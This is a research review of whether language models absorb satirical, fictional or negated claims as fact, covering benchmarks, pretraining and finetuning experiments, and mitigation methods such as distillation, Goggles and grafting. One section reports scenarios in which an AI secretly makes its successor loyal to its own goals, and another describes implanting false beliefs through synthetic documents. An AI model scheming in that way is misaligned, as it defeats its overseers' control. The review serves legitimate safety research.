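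*Phare*, a benchmark by researchers at the AI-testing company Giskard (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025), includes the closest thing to a test of what models retain from satire. The researchers took stories from *The Onion*, the French *Le Gorafi*, the Spanish *El Mundo Today* and other unreliable sources, and turned them into serious questions. They chose well-known sites partly because the models had probably trained on them. One question asks which country will send elite units to protect French institutions if the far-right Rassemblement National wins the elections. In the sample bad answer, a model names Italy, cites *Le Monde*, and describes a secret agreement between the two countries' leaders.

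Instructions to keep answers short made the models up to 20% worse at resisting such questions, a statistically significant effect for 11 of the 17 models. A model limited to a few words has no room to say that the question is based on a joke.

The question itself assumes that some country has such a plan, so a model that had never seen the article could accept the assumption and make up the rest. The errors therefore don't show that the models learned the stories from satirical sites. Satire published after a model's training data ended would make a good control. If the model fails equally often on old and new stories, its errors come from the questions. Only a higher failure rate on the old ones would suggest that it had learned something from the articles.

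### Eating rocks

The best-known failure with satire came in May 2024, when Google's AI Overviews, which places a machine-written summary above the search results, advised eating at least one small rock a day and credited geologists at the University of California, Berkeley. The advice came from a 2021 article in *The Onion*. Liz Reid, then head of Google Search, wrote in a company post that hardly any web pages discuss eating rocks seriously, and that a geological software company had republished the article on its own website. The summary linked to that site.

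In AI Overviews, the search engine retrieves pages and a model summarises them with their text in its prompt. The rock answer therefore shows that the search engine selected a bad page and that the model didn't recognise the joke in its prompt. It doesn't show that the model had learned in training that people should eat rocks. Testing that would have required asking the same model the same question with search switched off.

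The copy on the company's site also lacked the web address and surrounding headlines that would have identified the publisher as *The Onion*, so readers had to recognize the satire from the absurdity of the advice. People can usually do this, so the model's failure was real. However, a filter that blocked satirical sites by name would have missed the page.

The two kinds of error have different remedies. Google said it would limit satire and humour in the summaries, which changes the text the model receives but not its weights. A model that had learned the claim in training could repeat it without retrieving a source, so a better search filter would not help.

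Asking a current model about rocks would no longer settle anything. The incident produced many news stories, nearly all of which mention the advice to ridicule it. The training data of a model trained since then probably contains far more text debunking the claim than copies of the original article.

### A training experiment on satire and quotation

No one seems to have published a test of belief rate in a model finetuned on satire or quoted claims, with a matched control. Researchers could run one by adapting the synthetic documents that Slocum, Mayne and their colleagues used.

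For satire, researchers could invent perhaps 60 mildly surprising claims and write each one up as four articles. Two would name a famous satirical publication as the source, and two would name an invented local newspaper. In each pair, one article would surround the claim with absurd details and the other would be written straight. The claim has to stay the same in all four, since models resist egregious claims anyway. Before training, they should check that the model can recognise the satirical versions when they appear in its prompt. If the name of the satirical publication then lowers belief even in the straight articles, the model must be using what it learned about that source in pretraining. If only the absurd details lower belief, a model trained on a satirical article copied to a sober website would still be somewhat less likely to believe it.

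A test of quotation could present the same claims after "said", "claimed", "knew" and "pretended". A careful reader would accept a claim after "knew", reject it after "pretended", and remain undecided after the other two. Similar belief rates for all four verbs would mean that the model had ignored the framing verb. Other training documents could also show half of the speakers to be wrong about most things, to test whether implicit meta-learning works for people as it does for random tags.

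Direct questions would not be enough to measure the result. Tian and Rizoiu tested models with a game that required choosing cards based on facts about capitals. They found that a model could pass a direct test of a fact while its choices in the game still leaned towards the false answer it had trained on. Similarly, a model might say that Sheeran only claimed to have won, but still include him on the guest list when asked to plan a dinner for Olympic champions.

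## Whether the finetuning results hold for pretraining

Most of the evidence that models learn claims without the framing that marks them as fictional, quoted or false comes from finetuning, but most of the novels, satire and fact-checks that models are trained on are in their pretraining data. If models usually learn the framing along with the claims during pretraining, negation neglect matters mainly to people who finetune models on documents.

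### The Harry Potter objection

Pretraining collections contain a huge amount of fiction, including fan fiction and plot summaries, and most of it states false things in plain sentences. The frame is also weaker than in Mayne and colleagues' experiments, because fiction doesn't have a warning before and after every false statement. Models clearly learn the content, since they can answer questions about which house Harry Potter belongs to and who teaches potions. If training on framed falsehoods made models treat them as facts, current models should treat thousands of fictional characters and events as real.

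The finetuning results don't hold for pretraining. Before finetuning, Qwen3-14B gave Harry Potter a score of 1% on the real-or-fictional test. On the shorter test that Sutradhar and Roger used, the original Qwen3-8B separated real names from well-known fictional ones with a score of 0.992, where 1 is perfect. So next-token prediction on ordinary text seems able to teach a model both a claim and its frame, and the failures may come from the way researchers finetune.

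This is a strong argument against the view that models always lose the frame, though it doesn't show where a model learned that Harry Potter is fictional. If it learned this from the novels themselves, it should also learn that obscure novels are fictional, but it may not if it relied on other text or later training.

### Why models know that Harry Potter is fictional

Many web pages describe Harry Potter as a character, review the books or list the cast of the films. A model that treats him as real everywhere predicts these pages less well, as with the unlabelled documents in the calculation with Models A and B. If this is the explanation, models should make mistakes about novels they have learned well but that few people discuss. Suppose a mayor of Leeds resigns over a forged painting in a realistic novel that many websites copied but nobody reviewed. A model asked about past mayors of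 Leeds might then mention the resignation. Real examples are hard to find, because people usually discuss the books they copy. Mayne's team had a similar problem with retracted papers.

The stories also contain signs of their genre, such as flying broomsticks. If models rely on these, they should recognise fantasy as fiction but make mistakes about realistic novels.

Post-training may also teach models to distinguish fiction from fact, since developers train assistants to give accurate answers. If so, base models should treat Harry Potter as real more often than the assistants made from them. Testing this would require care, because a base model continues text in whatever voice the prompt suggests. It might answer a question about Harry's birthday in the voice of a fan who knows he is fictional, so the answer wouldn't show that the model treats him as real.

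The three explanations are compatible, but they make different predictions if only one of them is correct.

| Test | Other documents | Genre | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant asked about an obscure realistic novel it has memorised | Treats it as fact | Treats it as fact | Treats it as fiction |
| Assistant asked about an obscure fantasy novel it has memorised | Treats it as fact | Treats it as fiction | Treats it as fiction |
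| Assistant asked about a famous realistic novel | Treats it as fiction | Treats it as fact | Treats it as fiction |
| Base model asked about a famous fantasy novel | Treats it as fiction | Treats it as fiction | Often treats it as fact |

Genre can't be the whole explanation, because the Tyrell Corporation sounds like an ordinary company and Qwen3-14B's score for it was still only 3% before finetuning. Post-training doesn't correct every false claim. The base model that Nutter and colleagues trained on documents about PRISM-4 still treated PRISM-4 as real after post-training. But those documents had no frame, so a framed claim might have been easier to correct.

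The effect of finetuning on unrelated names gives some support to the first explanation. After ordinary synthetic document finetuning, Sutradhar and Roger's score for separating real names from well-known fictional ones fell only slightly, from 0.992 to 0.925. For names the researchers had made up, such as "orrenite" and "the Ondari River", it fell from 0.938 to 0.620. Many documents describe Hogwarts as fictional, while none describe orrenite at all. But orrenite also sounds like a real mineral, so genre could explain the difference. Testing an invented school of magic would help separate the two explanations, because it would share Hogwarts's genre but no documents would describe it as fictional.

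Harry Potter is therefore an easy case, because he is famous, he lives among wizards, and developers may well have trained assistants on questions about him. A minor claim in a realistic novel could lack all these advantages.

### How the experiments differ from pretraining

Researchers typically finetune on thousands of similar documents about one claim. If 10,000 such documents were spread evenly through Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion pretraining tokens, they would be about 590 million tokens apart. Finetuning experiments should therefore overstate how strongly a model would believe the claim if it saw the same documents in pretraining, because nearly every finetuning step reinforces the claim and little other text counteracts it.

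Researchers have only partly tested whether the finetuning results hold for pretraining. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that models learned from invented documents that made up 5% of the training data, and that larger models learned more, but any one novel makes up a far smaller share of pretraining data. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) used a more realistic setting, inserting passages about invented entities during pretraining. The passages imitated Wikipedia articles, so the study doesn't show how framing them as fiction, satire, quotation or debunking would have affected what the models learned.

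A high learning rate should also make belief more likely, because large steps can overwrite existing knowledge before the model learns to use the label. Rates in these experiments vary by a factor of 50, from 0.00001 in Jose and Stastny's study to 0.0005 for Penman's invented novelists. In Sutradhar and Roger's study, claims stayed within their frame at the lowest of three rates, but that frame stated the claim in advance and didn't label it false.

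Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for warning labels, though Mayne's team considers it worth doing. There is a theoretical reason to expect a difference. Some researchers think that training approximates Bayesian updating when the steps are small enough and the data is well mixed, and a Bayesian learner would take a warning into account. But it isn't obvious which finetuning learning rate would match pretraining. The same rate can affect a small adapter and a whole network quite differently, and pretraining averages each step over much more text.

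Most of the experiments train LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights, whereas pretraining changes every weight. An adapter might change what a model says without changing much of what it has learned about the world, which would make the experiments a poor guide to pretraining. It might also lack the capacity to store both a claim and an exception for labelled documents.

Mayne and colleagues' results are mostly evidence against the second possibility, because adapter rank made little difference and the model trained on 150 denials could fit the documents while rejecting the claim. But they tried ranks only up to 64, the maximum their training service allowed, so the first possibility remains open.

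Most of the experiments start from a finished assistant, and it is unclear in which direction this shifts the result. An assistant should resist the false claim about who won the 100 metres better than a model early in pretraining, because it already knows the answer. But finetuning an assistant on documents can also cause reality drift. Post-training might repair that drift if it came after the documents, as it does in ordinary development. Researchers have yet to test whether post-training would also correct a framed claim.

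Finetuning sets rarely contain other text that contradicts the claim. Of the differences from pretraining, this one has the best evidence and the clearest direction of effect, since adding the true account to labelled documents more than halved models' belief in the claim.

A member of Mayne's team recalls an informal test in which a model was trained on an even mix of supporting and locally negated documents. Belief in the more egregious claims ended up near zero, even though half of the documents presented them as true, with no frame. If that recollection is right, a model wouldn't need to identify a Harry Potter novel as fiction, as long as enough other text treats Harry as a character.

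An even mix of true and false text may not be enough for a model to favor the truth if it has no earlier knowledge. Krestnikov's small models, trained from scratch, showed almost no preference for correct solutions over equally common ones that followed one false rule. The models in the informal test had rejected the false claims before training, and half of their training documents explicitly denied those claims. Either could explain the better result. By contrast, *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2026) further trained pretrained models on equal numbers of plain true and false statements, and 27% to 33% of their answers were false.

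Pretraining probably implants claims about famous subjects less often than the experiments suggest. The experiments may be a better guide to claims about obscure subjects, because pretraining data, like the finetuning data, contains little text that contradicts them.

### Pretraining on stories about AI

The most relevant pretraining experiment, *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), tested whether text about misbehaving AI makes a model more likely to misbehave. The researchers compared four models, each with 6.9 billion weights. The first was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and another 50 billion in mid-training. For the second, they removed most text about AI using a list of blocked terms, which flagged about 9% of the pretraining data. The third and fourth were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which an AI faced a difficult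 choice. The AI acted badly in the third model's documents and well in the fourth's.

The documents took many forms, including news articles, research papers, science fiction passages and film summaries. To measure the effect, the researchers told each model that it was an AI and gave it 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The synthetic documents covered 2,671 scenarios. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

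| Training text | Bad choices, scenarios with matching documents | Bad choices, textbook scenarios | Scenarios with matching documents, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs acting badly | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs acting well | 9% | 6% | 13% |

Good examples had a large effect, which mostly lasted through post-training. Bad examples had a small effect that didn't extend to the textbook scenarios, and after post-training the model trained on them behaved better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. They trained each model only once because of the cost, so it is unclear how much the smaller differences would vary between runs.

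The timing of the documents also mattered. In another version, the researchers added synthetic documents about AIs acting badly only in the final billion tokens, where they made up half the text. The base model then made the bad choice 73.5% of the time, compared with 51% when it had trained on about ten times as many of these documents spread throughout. Limiting them to mid-training, still at about 1% of the text, gave 67%. This supports the suspicion that finetuning, which comes last and is highly concentrated, has more effect than the same text would have in pretraining. The researchers have no clear explanation for the pattern. When the documents were about AIs acting well, adding them late no longer had an advantage after post-training.

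These results show that models can pick up behaviour from descriptions of it in pretraining, but they show much less about frames. The synthetic documents mixed fiction with apparent news reports, and the main results don't separate the two. The filter used for the model without AI text removed most discussion of AI, whatever its author's attitude, so the improvement could have come from losing any part of it, not specifically the warnings and science fiction. Choosing an action is also different from asserting that a story is true. A model might learn from a film summary how AIs tend to behave without asserting that the events took place.

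Tice and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison that comes closer to testing the effect of fictional framing. They added two sets of stories to mid-training. One was a set of public-domain novels, including *Huckleberry Finn*, with a kind AI companion written into them. The other had 28,872 stories about a virtuous character named after a special token. Both sets were much less effective than the main documents about AIs behaving well.

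The stories differed in more than their fictional frame, so the frame may not explain the smaller effect. Many of their tokens described scenery and other characters, and few of the stories involved the high-stakes choices in the test. A fair comparison would use two versions of each scenario, a news report and a short story, with the same length and amount of AI behaviour.

When the researchers told the model it was the character in the second set of stories, it chose the bad action less often than the ordinary model. It may have learned the behaviour as belonging to that character, which would be a kind of frame, but the researchers had also removed most AI text from its training data. In the main experiment, removing that text was enough on its own to lower the rate of bad actions.

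The effect of the main documents may also be narrow. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a test of the same dataset on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's 2025 reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs acting well, another on the same number about AIs acting badly, and a third on neither set. All three then received the same reasoning training, with no safety training.

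On the original scenarios, the three models scored in the expected order, but closer together. In more realistic conversations, the model trained on good examples and the one trained on bad examples mostly scored similarly, and both did at least as well as the third. On tasks where the model had to act over several steps, the averages did not differ significantly. OpenAI calls these results preliminary, and 340 million tokens per model may have been too few. Still, the behaviour a model picks up from such documents may not extend far beyond situations like those in the text.

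### Rewriting the training text

The most direct way to settle the question is to change the framed documents in a pretraining collection, train the model again and see what it asserts. This requires a model whose developers have published its training text and intermediate versions, as the Olmo developers have. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, provide a general method:

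1. Choose test questions on which the model shows the behaviour of interest, and a stretch of training in which to study it.
2. Find the documents in that stretch that might have caused the behaviour.
3. Remove or edit them, return to the version of the model saved before that stretch, and repeat the training with everything else in the same order.
4. Compare the new model with the original on the test questions.

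The researchers tried this on ordinary facts with two OLMo 2 models. To stop a model learning that Paris is the capital of France, for example, they replaced documents that mentioned both names. This meant replacing 0.5% to 4.7% of the documents, depending on the model and the stretch of training. Accuracy on the selected facts fell, but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above what a model would score by always giving the most common answer. They suppressed learning completely only when they replaced every document that mentioned either name, up to 44% of the total.

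For science questions, the researchers used a keyword search to find relevant documents. Replacing these documents lowered the smaller model's accuracy on one set of questions from 90% to 48%. Many of them did not contain enough information to answer the question, so the search had probably missed others that mattered.

This would be a serious problem for a test with Harry Potter. Researchers would have to find nearly all the commentary about him, including pages that mention only Hogwarts or an actor from the films. They would also have to go back to a version of the model that hadn't learned about him, which might mean training from scratch. An obscure realistic novel would be much easier to test with, provided the model had learned its plot.

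They could then train a model on each of four versions of the collection: the full version, one without the commentary, one without the novel's frame (its title page and any description of it as a novel), and one without either. If commentary prevents belief, removing it should make the model more likely to assert events from the plot, even with the title page in place. If the novel's frame is enough, removing the commentary should make little difference. Testing each model before and after the same post-training would also show what post-training adds.

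Nadkarni and colleagues got slightly different results when they repeated identical training, which they attribute to how the work is divided between processors. In one case, accuracy had a standard deviation of nearly 5 points over three runs. A test with one novel would therefore need several runs and preferably many claims from the plot.

Adding invented claims would avoid most of the search problem, because the researchers would control every document about those claims. It could also be affordable. One of Tice and colleagues' models cost about $35,000 to train, and *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) proposes running many pretraining experiments in a single training run. The paper reproduced several earlier findings this way, with little effect on the model's overall performance, and tested whether the experiments interfered with each other.

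A single pretraining run could include several hundred plausible claims about invented people. Some would appear in plain reports, some in reports that follow a warning, some in short stories and some in local negations. For half of the claims in each group, other documents would describe them as false or fictional. The number of documents per claim could range from ten to a few thousand, to cover both obscure and popular texts.

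The claims could still interfere with one another. If the same warning appeared above hundreds of claims and other documents contradicted half of them, the model could learn what the warning means from that half and apply it to the rest. Researchers could check for this with a second run that leaves out all the contradicting documents.

The most informative result would be the belief rate for claims that appear only in documents warning that they are false. If the model asserted these about as often as claims from plain reports, negation neglect would not depend on finetuning, and obscure false claims in existing pretraining collections would be a concern. If it mostly rejected them, researchers could concentrate the same documents at the end of training to see whether the neglect returned.

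## Training methods that preserve the frame

Some developers need to train on false or forbidden material now, before anyone runs such an experiment. They can try to preserve the frame by changing the training text, the loss, the gradients or the version of the model they train.

Suppose a developer trains a model on documents about Brennan Holloway, the invented dentist, and a user then asks who he is. The training has preserved the frame only if the model answers with something like "He is a made-up dentist from a set of test documents". If it answers that he is a dentist in Portland, the frame is lost. If it answers that it has never heard of him, it avoids the false belief only because it learned nothing. The share of answers that reject the claim is therefore a better measure here than the belief rate.

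### Changing the text

Because models mostly learn local negations correctly, a developer could use a language model to rewrite each labelled document so that the document's own sentences deny the claim. This is practical for a short list of known falsehoods, though the evidence covers only two claims.

However, the rewriting destroys much of the original, such as the dialogue and description that make a novel useful training text. A less destructive rewrite could put the frame inside each sentence without denying anything, as a plot summary does with "In the novel, Sheeran wins the final". This might work for the same reason local negation does, but Mayne and colleagues tested only denials.

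Filtering removes framed falsehoods from the training data, so a model can't learn either the false claims or their corrections from that text. Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) object in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* that removing particular false claims doesn't teach a model to reject falsehoods in general. The model may then first encounter a rumour in a user's question.

An imperfect filter could even increase the share of documents that support a rumour. Fact-checks state the rumour plainly and are easy to find with a keyword search, while copies of the rumour may use different words. Suppose a collection has 40 fact-checks of a rumour and 10 copies of it, and a filter removes 38 of the fact-checks and 5 of the copies. The share of documents that support the rumour rises from 20% to 71%.

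### Adding the source

A developer can also keep every document and tell the model where each one came from. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of the text. They left the domain out of the loss, so the model could use it but wasn't trained to predict it. In a "cooldown" over the last 10% of pretraining, they used documents without domains so that the model would also work without them.

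A model with 1.6 billion weights, trained this way on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests. An ordinary model scored 55.7% after the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. The first model had also learned something about what different sites are like, answering 60.9% of a set of common-sense questions correctly when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% when it began with 4chan's.

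Replacing the domains with meaningless codes still worked, and Gao and colleagues conclude that domains mainly group documents from the same source. Krasheninnikov and colleagues similarly found that a model can learn how reliable a random tag is. These findings suggest that a model could learn to treat everything from *The Onion* alike, even if nobody tells it that the site is satirical.

But the study didn't test whether the model asserted fewer claims from satire or fiction. The model scored 38.5% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, compared with 35.2% for the ordinary model. With one training run per model and several hundred questions, that difference could be chance. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) also treats whether metadata helps in general as an open question, and uses artificial languages to investigate it.

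The cooldown, in which text appears without its source, could undo some of the benefit for satire. When Gao and colleagues skipped it, the model's accuracy on one set of science questions was 28.8% when the prompt didn't include a domain, compared with 44.1% with the cooldown. Some of what the model had learned was apparently available only when the prompt included a domain. This is a defect for science, but a developer might want it for satire, so a sensible variant would leave satire and fiction out of the cooldown.

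### Model immunization

Raza and colleagues propose adding a small dose of falsehoods to the finetuning data, each explicitly labeled as false and paired with a correction. They call this model immunization, by analogy with vaccines, and their experiment gives it some support. They collected 1,611 false claims about politics, health and science from fact-checkers and mixed them with 30,609 ordinary questions and answers, so that the false claims made up 5% of the examples. They finetuned four models with 3.8 to 8 billion weights on this mixture and tested them on 200 false claims that were not in the training data.

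On average, the models went from rejecting 46% of these claims to rejecting 76%, and their accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 40% to 53%. A model whose training claims were all about health rejected 84% of new health claims, 69% of science claims and 62% of political ones. The dose also affected Mistral-7B's results.

| False claims in the mixture | False claims rejected | General knowledge score |
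|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 47.5% | 58.4% |
| 2% | 64.5% | 58.2% |
| 5% | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| 10% | 83.5% | 57.1% |
| 20% | 85.0% | 55.2% |

Some of the improvement could come from training on the ordinary questions, because the model in the first row had no finetuning. But the steady increase with dose suggests that the false claims also contributed. A more serious problem is that a model that called every claim false would score 100% on rejection. Raza and colleagues acknowledge the risk that a model will refuse legitimate questions, but they report no rejection rate for true claims. They also describe their argument as mainly conceptual and leave wider testing to future work.

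The gains, if real, are in how a model answers when someone presents it with a false claim, and they don't show what it would learn from a false document. A direct test would immunise a model, finetune it on Mayne and colleagues' labelled documents about Sheeran, and compare its belief rate with that of a model finetuned on the same documents without immunisation. The transfer from health to politics gives some reason to expect a benefit. But existing assistants can already reject labelled claims in a prompt, and that ability does not protect them in training.

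### Leaving the claim out of the loss

Mayne and colleagues informally tried putting a description of the claim in the user's message and excluding that description from the loss. Of the methods with promising results, this one requires the fewest resources. A language model could write the description from the document, which would stay intact.

Sutradhar and Roger's study, which used the same idea on a larger scale, suggests that this may not be enough. At their lowest learning rate, the claims stayed out of answers without the tagged line that had introduced them. But 5.6% of the training examples were ordinary instructions, answered by the original model, with no tag, an empty tag or a tag containing an irrelevant fact. When a version was trained on documents alone, the claims appeared in answers without the tag at a rate of 0.56 at the same learning rate and 0.77 at the highest.

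The ordinary examples probably penalised the model for asserting claims in normal conversation, as the 150 questions did in Mayne and colleagues' experiment on Vesuvius. Developers who try the excluded paragraph should therefore include such examples too. They should also check whether the model has learned nothing about the claim or asserts it whenever a user writes a similar paragraph. Sutradhar and Roger's training was meant to produce the second behaviour, but it would be a fault in a public chatbot.

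### Learning from a model that has read the frame

Models account for a frame much better when it appears in a prompt than when it appears in training text. In-context distillation, or context distillation, uses this difference. One copy of the model, the teacher, answers questions about a document with the document and an explanation of its frame in its prompt. Training then adjusts a second copy, the student, to give similar answers without the document or the explanation.

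To measure how far apart the two are, researchers usually compare their probabilities for each token of an answer with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In one direction, this is

KL(student ‖ teacher) = Σ p_student(token) × log [p_student(token) / p_teacher(token)],

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. Suppose someone asks whether Holloway exists. The teacher, which has read that he is fictional, gives "No" a probability of 0.9 and "Yes" 0.1. If the student has the two reversed, the divergence is 1.76 nats. It falls to zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

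Penman trained a model on the unlabelled documents about Sheeran or the dentist and added this divergence to the usual loss:

total loss = loss on the documents + β × divergence from the teacher.

The model learns the content from the documents and the frame from the teacher's answers. After training, models treated the claim as false in 95% of answers about Sheeran and all answers about the dentist. Penman's appendix gives 90% for Sheeran, so small differences between methods on this claim mean little. Values of β from 0.5 to 2 worked about equally well, so the method doesn't seem to need careful tuning.

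However, the developer needs new questions and new teacher answers for every subject. Penman estimates that the 74 invented novelists and other subjects would have required about 1,000 more questions, and did not run the method on those subjects. The frame also might not last if the developer kept training on the documents after removing the teacher. Mayne and colleagues' denials worked in a similar way, and without them the model soon returned to asserting the claim.

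How developers generate the answers may also matter. They can train the student on answers the teacher wrote (off-policy), or have the student write answers and score them by the teacher's probabilities (on-policy). *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (2026) finds, on two sets of questions about documents, that purely on-policy training is worse at teaching a model a document's content. It is least efficient where the document contains information the student could not have guessed. An untrained student will hardly ever write, unprompted, that Brennan Holloway is an invented dentist, so the teacher has few chances to reinforce that answer. Teacher-written answers, which Penman used, therefore look safer for unfamiliar claims.

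### Goggles: editing the gradient

Penman's own method, Goggles, is meant to avoid repeating this work for every document. It trains a set of small networks once, then uses them to adjust how a model learns from documents the networks have never processed. The documents need no labels. Each network, called an editor, is attached to one part of the LoRA adapter and is active only while gradients are computed during training.

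Training the editors involves two loops. The inner loop is ordinary finetuning with one change:

1. The model tries to predict an unlabelled document, and training computes the gradient *g* for the adapter's weights in the usual way.
2. An editor receives three inputs for each token: the activations that enter its part of the adapter, the gradient that arrives at the output, and what the adapter currently adds to the model at that point.
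3. The editor produces a correction *r*, and the training algorithm updates the weights with *g* + *r* instead of *g*.
4. After 20 such steps, the outer loop begins.

The outer loop checks what the model has learned and improves the editors:

1. It compares the model's probabilities with those of a teacher that has read the document and been told its frame. The questions are about the document's claims.
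2. It makes a second comparison on unrelated questions, where the answers should stay the same as the original model's.
3. It adds up the two divergences and adjusts the editors to reduce the total. The editors learn to produce corrections that add the frame without changing other answers.
4. The inner loop then continues or starts again with a fresh adapter, often on a different subject.

Penman repeated the outer loop 700 times, using about 40,000 machine-written documents on 4,000 subjects and four of Mayne and colleagues' six claims, leaving out those about Sheeran and the dentist. Tracing the effect of a correction through a long training run takes too much memory, so each outer step traced it through only two stretches of three steps. The inner runs began at 20 steps and gradually lengthened to as many as 300. The longer runs were essential, because editors trained only on short runs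 badly damaged the model in a long one, reducing its TruthfulQA score from 0.70 to 0.12.

After that, the editors stay fixed. A developer can attach them when finetuning on a new false document and detach them otherwise. The finished adapter has the same structure as any other, so the model runs as usual.

Penman tested two frames. In one, the teacher treats the content as fictional. In the other, it attributes the content to a safety test by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The figures below are the shares of answers that treat the claim as false.

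| Claim | Labelled documents, ordinary training | Goggles, fictional frame | Goggles, Redwood frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheeran won the 100 metres | 0.22 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| The dentist in Portland | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 24 invented novelists | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 50 other invented subjects | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

These improvements are large, and they also occurred with invented subjects, so they don't depend on the model already knowing the truth. The Redwood version gives the best evidence that a model can retain a detailed frame. When the model rejected the dentist claim, it named the stated source in 79% of its answers, and it never named the source on neutral questions. With Sheeran, it named the source in only 10% of rejections, perhaps because it could just say that someone else won.

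Side effects seem small. TruthfulQA scores matched the original model's, and answers about the real facts surrounding each invented subject changed very little. Oddly, the adapters changed the model about 12 times as strongly in their main direction as ordinary adapters did. Capping this growth didn't noticeably reduce the effect on either of the two claims tested.

The method also has important limits:

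- Training the editors for one frame takes about 190 GPU-hours (12 hours on 16 Nvidia H100 chips). A different frame, base model or adapter configuration requires new editors.
- All the results come from LoRA adapters on Qwen3-8B. Penman has not tried the method on a larger model, on full-weight training or in pretraining.
- According to Penman, the frame fails to appear if the learning rate is lower than the one used to train the editors.

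The last point is puzzling because the successful runs on Sheeran and the dentist used a tenth of that rate. But those runs lasted 656 steps, compared with 20 for the other subjects. The editors may therefore need the adapter to change by a certain total amount, through either a high rate or a long run. If so, the method could still fail on a false document that appears only a few times in a large training set.

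Penman says that the frame persists when further finetuning pushes the model back towards the claim. The frame held throughout the long runs, but the editors were active for every false document. A harder test would be to detach the editors halfway and continue training on the same documents, as Mayne and colleagues did when they removed the denials.

Someone also has to decide which documents go through the editors. This choice is easy for synthetic documents, but a historical novel mixes invented people with real places, and the editors might teach the model that the places are fictional too. Penman suggests using Goggles to train on examples of misconduct without teaching a model to misbehave, but all the tests so far involve factual claims.

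### Grafting and document tags

Researchers use grafting and masked document tags to implant content with less damage to the rest of the model. Neither method marks the content as false, but both protect frames the model already has, such as the knowledge that Harry Potter is a fictional character, from the reality drift that synthetic documents can cause.

In grafting, Nutter and colleagues train on the base model and add the resulting change in weights to the finished assistant:

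grafted model = assistant + (base model trained on the documents − base model).

Grafting never trains the assistant directly on the documents, so it is less likely to disturb what the assistant learned in post-training. On five of Mayne and colleagues' false claims, without labels, Qwen3-14B's belief rate was 82% after grafting and 93% after ordinary finetuning of the assistant. The gap between real and made-up names on the real-or-fictional test fell from 87 points to 81 after grafting and to 67 after ordinary finetuning. The average score on several ability tests fell from 79 to 78 after grafting and to 64 after ordinary finetuning.

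The result seems to depend on where training starts. Nutter and colleagues trained separate adapters on a 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model before post-training and at three later stages, then added each to the final assistant. The adapter from before post-training left the original 72-point gap at 70, while the others reduced it to between 42 and 49. This supports the view that the drift comes from interference with post-training, though all the adapters were trained on the same documents about an AI system that promotes animal welfare.

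Grafting helped less in other settings. It avoided 37% of the drift on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion weights, and 34% in a test with a shorter post-training of 200,000 examples. In the latter test, a model that learned the documents before post-training had almost no drift, so grafting is an imperfect substitute for the full process.

Grafting can also weaken the intended effect. With the PRISM-4 documents, Llama 3.3 70B's score for showing the intended habit rose from 27 to 75 with ordinary finetuning but only to 43 with grafting. The gap between methods was smaller in Qwen3-14B, where the score rose from 25 to 61 with ordinary finetuning and to 54 with grafting. A second stage of training on conversations reduced the gap in Llama to about 2 points.

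A masked document tag, like the artificial tag that Slocum and colleagues left out of the loss, is simpler and, unlike the excluded paragraph, contains no information about the claim. It probably helps by letting the model link the unusual features of these documents, such as confident descriptions of unknown companies, to the tag instead of to text in general.

In Qwen3-14B, the tag reduced the average score for well-known fictional things from 51.7% to 25.7%, on a scale where 100% means "real". For made-up names, the score fell from 58.8% to 27.7%. Combining the tag with grafting reduced the scores further, to 16.0% and 9.7%. But the tag also lowered the score for the intended habit, by 12.8 points without grafting and 9.6 points with it, so developers can't assume that the tag reduces only unwanted effects.

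### Choosing between the methods

The table compares how the methods treat a framed or implanted claim. Its figures mix belief rates, rejection rates and other measures from different models, so readers can't use them to rank the methods.

| Method | What it changes | Result for the claim | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local denials | Text | Belief rates of 0% and 7% | Loses much of the original document |
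| Filtering | Text | No learning from the removed text | Removes corrections and may miss copies |
| Web domain before each document | Text and loss | Unknown | No test with satire or fiction |
| Immunization | Text | Rejection of unseen false claims rose from 46% to 76% | No test of learning from false documents |
| Excluded paragraph | Loss | No belief | One informal trial; the model may learn nothing |
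| In-context distillation | Loss | 95% and 100% of answers rejected it | New questions and teacher answers for each subject |
| Goggles | Gradient | 94% and 76% of answers rejected it | About 190 GPU-hours per frame; one 8B model |
| Grafting | Checkpoint | Belief rate of 82%, as intended | Does not mark the claim as false |
| Masked document tag | Text and loss | Implanted, with less reality drift | Weakens the intended behaviour |

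For a few known falsehoods, in-context distillation has the strongest results and local denials are the easiest to produce. Goggles is more attractive when there are thousands of false documents on different subjects, because training the editors takes the same effort however many documents there are. None of these methods handles an ordinary web collection, where nobody has sorted the satire from the news. Using web domains is the most practical option there, since the collections usually include them already.

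Combining some of these methods looks promising. For example, a developer could train a base model on local denials and add the resulting weight changes to the assistant, which might teach the assistant that the claim is false while limiting the drift. To compare the methods, researchers would need to test them on the same claims and the same model, and report how often the model asserts each claim, rejects it or shows no knowledge of it. They should then stop using the method, continue training on the original documents and measure how long the frame lasts.
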